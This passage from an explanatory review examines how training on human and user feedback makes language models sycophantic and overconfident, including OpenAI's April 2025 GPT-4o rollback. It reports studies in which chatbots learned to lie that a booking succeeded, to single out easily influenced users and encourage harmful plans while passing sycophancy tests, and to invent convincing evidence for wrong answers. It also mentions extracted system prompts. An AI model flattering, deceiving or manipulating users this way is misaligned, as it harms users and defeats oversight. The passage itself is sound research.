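If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ is its average over the corrections, the right penalty for a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

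In the worked example, $m_1/m_0 = e^2$, so $\lambda = 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. This penalty cancels the reward gap exactly and keeps agreement at 20%. The paper proves that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, so it preserves as much as possible of what else the training taught. Developers could also use one penalty for all prompts with false claims. This would keep average agreement from rising, but it could still rise on some prompts.

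The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic stays that way. The researchers also did not test the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 paper in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-n sampling.

$A$ is difficult to measure. Developers could ask another language model or train a small classifier to detect agreement, but a chatbot can endorse a claim without stating it, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. A policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which makes the detector another proxy. The penalty also applies only to prompts with false claims, so the developer has to know which claims are false. That is easy for a trivia question with a stored answer but much harder for a user's account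 of an argument with a friend.

### Agreement from other stages of training

Sycophancy also has sources other than human comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The models came from five families, and most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study measured how much a user's claim changed the probability a model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions.

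Every pretrained model already moved towards a claim that came before the question, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Much of this was not really deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.

The tendency to drop an answer in conversation had a different origin. When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training dropped them more often. The increase appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons. Training on comparisons then made the Tülu 3 models less likely to give in and the OLMo 2 models more likely to. We should expect this variation if the reward can favor either giving in or holding firm.

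Yao and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with a common measure of sycophancy, the share of answers a model changes. Later training made models much surer of their answers. A surer model changes fewer answers even if a user's claim affects it just as much, and it keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The tests covered only short multiple-choice exchanges, so the results may differ in longer conversations.

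Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on instructions that emphasised the value, and again on instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of cases in the first condition and 36.9% in the second. The rate was higher in the first condition for all 20 values, and the gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement.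 With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

### How sycophantic current models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sent 3,298 messages to 14 models released up to early 2026. In each message, an invented user tried to get the model to agree with a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with some Claude models near the low end. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

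Many chatbots now keep notes on their users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message made all 14 models more sycophantic, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the added text alone did not cause the increase. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often it happens in everyday use.

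Newer models may do better, though possibly with a drawback. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Something similar happened with the reward models whose developers removed a preference for long answers and ended up with a preference for short ones.

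### Effects on users

Most of these tests use claims that someone can check, but people also ask chatbots whether they behaved well. Myra Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the answers with people's. According to Lee's (2026) summary in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean magazine article, people endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so about 49 percentage points more often. Cheng's team also used around 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Most commenters had judged these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. Most commenters can be mistaken, so this figure measures disagreement with them rather than error.

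*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 2,405 participants. In a live-chat experiment, a sycophantic chatbot raised people's conviction that they were right by 1.06 points on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51 points. Participants nonetheless rated its answers 0.38 points higher for quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

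Hall and Hart found a similar conflict in an experiment with 438 people, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each participant discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one with no special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were keener to return to it, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

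In both experiments, the people being flattered also gave the ratings. Training the chatbot on their approval would make it more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* gives roughly this explanation for the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

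## Approval ratings and return visits: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two posts by OpenAI and from employees who later spoke to newspapers. According to these sources, OpenAI used its users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release the update.

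### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the two posts, explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight on each reward shapes how the model behaves. Engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model and test it before release.

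The April update combined changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, more recent data and a new use of feedback. Users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI turned these clicks into an additional reward. It had good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The clicks also cost nothing and come from people who asked a real question, whereas contractors mostly judge replies to other people.

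The new model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the model, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns.

Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its written guidelines for the model. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers. It chose to release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

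OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

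### OpenAI's diagnosis

According to OpenAI, changes that had each looked beneficial combined to weaken the company's "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Testing the changes separately could easily miss such a problem. Suppose a chatbot flatters its user in 3% of answers, and each of three changes shifts the reward enough to double the odds of flattery. Any one change raises the rate to about 6%, which a tester might not notice. When the shifts in the reward add up, the odds multiply, so all three changes together raise the odds eightfold and the rate to about 20%.

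OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no experiment to confirm it. The obvious experiment would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, change nothing else, and compare how sycophantic the two versions are. Without that, other causes remain possible. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a user profile made all 14 of their models more sycophantic, which makes memory a more plausible contributor.

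The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes a post by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the later one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the texts are genuine, some of the flattery may have come from the prompt rather than from training. OpenAI said that Sunday's new prompt removed much of the harm, but that doesn't show the old prompt was the cause, because a prompt can also suppress a habit that training created.

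### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that one of several candidate versions in the A/B test, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

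OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but doesn't mention that return visits helped HH win. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company at the time. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the practice, saying that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

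The accounts also differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

The newspaper identifies the cause more definitely than OpenAI did, saying the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis, but the new thumbs reward can't fully explain the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

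*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, suggests that the sycophancy had an older source. In it, people involved in the training say that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned against overusing the choices.

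The effect on usage was large. In the same report, reposted by Low (2025), someone who worked on the model calls the rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump". Users may have valued things that a science test doesn't measure, such as friendlier or clearer explanations. Still, the jump in usage gave engineers a strong incentive to keep using the signal that seemed to have produced it.

### A/B tests select for what they measure

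When a company A/B tests several models and releases the one that users return to most, it is selecting for return visits, though companies usually treat such a test as a check on a finished product. This selection is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single answers. Choosing among five candidates is mild selection, about 0.8 nats by the best-of-n formula, but the effects can build up because each winner can become the starting point for the next update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year.

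The April test was also weak because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to see whether it was better. We should expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved, just as a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model keeps scoring well under it on new prompts. The expert testers' impressions were subjective, but they depended less on the reward, so they were more informative than we would expect from so few people.

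Test users liked the model, yet it drew complaints immediately after its release. One possible reason is that people enjoy flattery until they notice that everyone gets it. Goldman writes that ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer" and that the praise felt good, until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A rating given in the first minute would have captured only the good feeling. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

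### Rewarding longer conversations and return visits

An earlier experiment made users' behaviour the explicit target. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on the app's logs. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a message, another whether the user would accept it without pressing a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four possible replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

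The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, so this ordering is likely but not certain. Even so, a company can't assume that two measures of engagement will rise together. The paper's abstract links the two by saying that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. In the 30-day test, the version that raised retention by that much lengthened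 conversations by only 16.8%.

Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

Even best-of-4, a mild form of optimisation, had a large effect on how many people came back. The paper is rough, with "X%" in place of some results, and it doesn't measure whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot is supposed to be entertaining, so engagement is close to the real goal. This is reasonable for an app that offers conversations with fictional characters, but much less so for a chatbot that people consult about a medical result or a quarrel.

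A study at Meta comes closer to the comparison missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to users' approval. They measured approval by the heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. A reward model learned to predict which answers would get one. All three versions were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

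| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Both changes are relative to the version with no weight on hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts. As the weight rose, helpfulness scores fell further, and both versions lost some safety. The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly". When optimisation went too far, the model began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. This is causal Goodhart, since a warm farewell often follows a good conversation but doesn't make it good.

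The heart reward also penalised some appropriate refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. They preferred the version that gave the heart reward the smaller weight, which kept most of its helpfulness and still earned more hearts. At least on these measures, then, a developer can give approval a small role in training with only a modest loss of helpfulness. They did not report a separate test for sycophancy.

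### When only a few users are easily influenced

Averages over a million prompts can hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and gave feedback, which the researchers converted into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They trained the chatbot on these labels and repeated the process for several rounds.

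In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to respond badly when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had gone through. In another set, modelled on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. They approved of answers that encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to give such answers.

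Most real people would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users easy to influence and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when 2% were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while it treated nearly everyone else properly. The background information usually hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed this hint.

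An A/B test might well favour such a model. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among the 2% and changes nothing for anyone else. Average approval then rises by 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted the 2% scored no worse than it had before training. A developer who adds a general sycophancy test before release may therefore still miss the problem.

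The remedies they tried worked only partly. Adding safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Goldman a similar warning about the April update: training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious".

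These results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't measure how often this happens. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful answers, and no real person took part. The share of real users at risk may be far below 2%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's 2025 analysis found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would still be about 560,000 people, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

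Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. It has far more information about a user, from their messages and stored memories.

### Whether long-term satisfaction is a better target

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would fix some of the problem. A user who is wrongly told that a flight is booked will click thumbs-up, but will feel differently on learning at the airport that there is no booking. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may also rate the advice lower six months later.

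Long-term measures are harder to use, however. If a person comes back next month, it is difficult to tell which of a hundred answers brought them back. Han and colleagues found that a reward model could predict hearts well, but they caution that retention is much harder to model. Irvine and colleagues note that measuring retention is slow and expensive because the same people have to keep the same chatbot for the whole period.

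A more basic objection is that people also come back to things they depend on. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises research in which people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, or who saw it as a friend, tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and lonely people may use chatbots more. But the findings mean that heavy use doesn't prove a chatbot is doing someone good.

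Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Some protested because they found its replacement cold. Any measure of long-term satisfaction would count these users as a success. Some of them may have been well served by a warm chatbot and others may have been unable to let go of it, but return visits don't distinguish between the two groups.

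Asking users whether they are satisfied would help, but they can't report harm they don't notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the flattering chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or that person's point of view. A user who never hears the other side may stay pleased with the advice for years. To find out whether the advice was good, a developer would have to measure something outside the chat, such as whether the two people made up.

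There is little direct evidence on what training for long-term approval would do. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the chatbot for approval over up to ten exchanges and saw no significant increase in harm compared with rewarding it over one or two. But the training was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

### What changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. The second change directly addresses the April decision. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

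OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said the company was working on better measures of long-term usefulness and had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details of the change. It also said OpenAI cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for, but still pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

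The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman called for "better use of user signals". Low's repost of the Wall Street Journal report adds that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on those signals.

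In January 2026, when OpenAI announced plans to test advertising, it made a firmer promise about time: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The promise doesn't cover return visits, the measure that reportedly helped HH win.

Anthropic takes a more sceptical view of return visits. *Claude is a space to think*, which it published in February 2026, argues that advertising would encourage a company to maximise how much time people spend and how often they return, and that neither is necessarily aligned with being helpful. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how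 to write it.

That describes the goal better than a count of visits does, but it's much harder to measure. These are statements of policy, and outsiders can't check how much weight either company gives to user behaviour in training. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people coming back, whether or not it runs advertising.

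## Confident tone as a stand-in for accuracy

People often have to judge an answer before they can find out whether it is true. A rater may have a few minutes for a question about tax law, and a user may learn only weeks later that the advice was wrong. Tone is one of the few clues they have. Among people it is a fairly good one, because someone who knows a subject usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing, and anyone who is often confidently wrong loses credibility. A rater who sees each answer once, without knowing which model wrote it, can't track which models are often confidently wrong.

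How confidently an answer is worded strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% when it began "I believe it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

### How hedging comes to cost reward

Suppose users ask when various bridges opened, and a rater compares two answers to each question. Both answers give the same year, but one sounds certain and the other is hedged. The year is right for 70% of the questions. The rater looks it up for a fifth of them, choosing the confident answer if the year is right and the hedged one if it is wrong. For the rest, the rater judges by tone and chooses the confident answer three times out of four.

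| How often the confident answer wins | Year is right | Year is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater looks up every year | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Rater looks up none | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rater looks up a fifth | 80% | 60% | 74% |

When raters check a fifth of the years, the confident answer wins most comparisons even when it is wrong. A reward model that can't tell right years from wrong ones learns the confident answer's overall win rate of 74%, which is a reward gap of about 1.05 points under the Bradley–Terry model. A policy that starts out hedging half the time and trains to the optimum with $\beta = 0.2$ ends up hedging in about one in 190 answers, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

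More checking helps only if the reward model can tell whether an answer is correct. If it can, hedging on wrong years earns a higher reward than confidence once the rater looks up more than a third of them. If it can't, even a rater who checks everything teaches it to favour confidence, because the confident answer is the better one in 70% of the comparisons. Comparisons record which answer won but not by how much, so they don't reflect that a confident mistake may do far more harm than a needless hedge.

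Other parts of training can make a model sound too sure, such as length penalties and benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know."

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some prompts they instructed the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and in others to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The crowdworkers who marked the errors did not see these instructions and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully marked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

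| Tone | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found more than three times as many in the cautious ones. The same pattern appeared for responses that misrepresented the text they were given.

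The figures are rough, since they come from about 60 responses for each kind of instruction, and the researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, it is hard to see why the crowdworkers would find the fewest errors in the assertive responses unless the tone swayed them.

A separate group rated each response's overall quality, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the response seemed. Hosking and colleagues caution that this doesn't show which causes which. The instruction to be cautious sometimes changed the content too. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which a rater would be right to mark down whatever the tone.

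Quality ratings also depended little on accuracy. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A policy trained on such scores would score higher by making up an answer than by refusing.

The paper has only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but the models also differed in many other ways. Cohere's Command 52B got good ratings with a less assertive tone, so a model doesn't have to sound certain to please raters.

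### Reward models favour stated confidence

A chatbot can also state its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used such numbers to look for the same bias in reward models. They made two copies of each response from a standard reward model test, identical except for the last line, which gave a confidence score from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. For example, an explanation of how to clean a car might end with "Confidence: 2".

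The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the researchers added a high confidence score to the worse of two responses and a low one to the better, the models chose the worse response much more often than they had without the scores. The models probably didn't learn this directly from raters, because comparison datasets rarely include confidence scores. They may have learned to favour confident wording and applied that preference to numbers.

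Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured calibration error, the average gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, RLHF reduced the error in nine of twelve comparisons. But in all nine, accuracy rose by more than the calibration error fell. This suggests that the model's stated confidence also went up, and that its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

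The model was already badly overconfident before RLHF, so the reward model's bias can't have caused that earlier overconfidence. When it answered school mathematics problems without showing its working, it got 12% right and had a calibration error of 86 percentage points, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 98%.

The researchers tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to score a preferred response higher when it comes with high confidence, and a rejected response higher when it comes with low confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

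$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to the reward if the answer scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below.

When the Llama model answered common-sense questions without showing its working, its calibration error was 4.6 points with the adjusted reward, compared with 17.3 with ordinary RLHF. Its scores on a general test of conversation hardly changed. But when it answered school mathematics questions without showing its working, the error was still 80 points with the adjusted reward.

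Both remedies depend on the preferred answer being the one that deserves confidence. Developers can therefore use them without knowing the right answers, but if raters prefer a convincing mistake, the policy will learn to be confident about it. A reward that compares stated confidence with a known answer would avoid this problem.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A policy can also learn to give better-sounding reasons for a wrong answer. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), although a later review disputes its results.

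Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and generated an argument for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

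The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

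| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Even before RLHF, though, evaluators on the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

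Tone alone doesn't explain why the evaluators were misled. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterward its inventions were more plausible and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of those in the full benchmark.

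When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in that paper's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking, and may account for much of what the paper found. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

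The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. They do suggest that people with little time can miss many errors when a model has learned, for whatever reason, to make its answers look right.

### Whether newer reward models still penalise doubt

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested for length bias also penalised hedging. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, topped a public leaderboard at the time. They used four sets of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. They argue that a reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones on a subject should rank direct right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

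None of the five did this reliably. When the right answer included the hedge, they were on average 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a direct wrong answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges, in points | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
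| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The oldest model has the smallest loss, but it was close to guessing anyway and so had little accuracy to lose.

The results for wrong answers are worse. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions and 2.4% of those in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its preference for directness barely depended on whether it could identify the right answer. On MMLU, it scored the direct version of the right answer higher 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

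The correction resembles the one for length. The researchers average the model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtract the average over direct ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the activations $h$ before the model computes its score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for hedging nearly disappeared or slightly reversed. On MMLU, the corrected Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer, compared with 34% when it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

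A similar correction for explicit statements of low, medium or high confidence had a bigger drawback. For each model, the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level it favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences had been more informative before correction. Half-strength correction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

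Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the scores corrected for hedging, so it remains unclear how much less confident its answers would be. They also used a single stock phrase to express doubt, and a policy could learn to sound confident in ways that this correction doesn't affect.

### Clear answers and certain answers

Raters may be right to penalise hedging, because users want clear answers. A disclaimer at the start of every reply is tiresome and carries no information. Too much caution can also make a model useless. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

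An answer can be clear without claiming to be certain. "The bridge opened in 1932" is already clear, and adding "definitely" makes a claim about how good the evidence is. "It opened in the early 1930s, but I'm not sure of the year" is just as easy to understand, and it shows the reader which part to check. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models express doubt, similarly puts plain statements in a middle category with words like "likely", between hedges such as "I think" and assertions such as "definitely".

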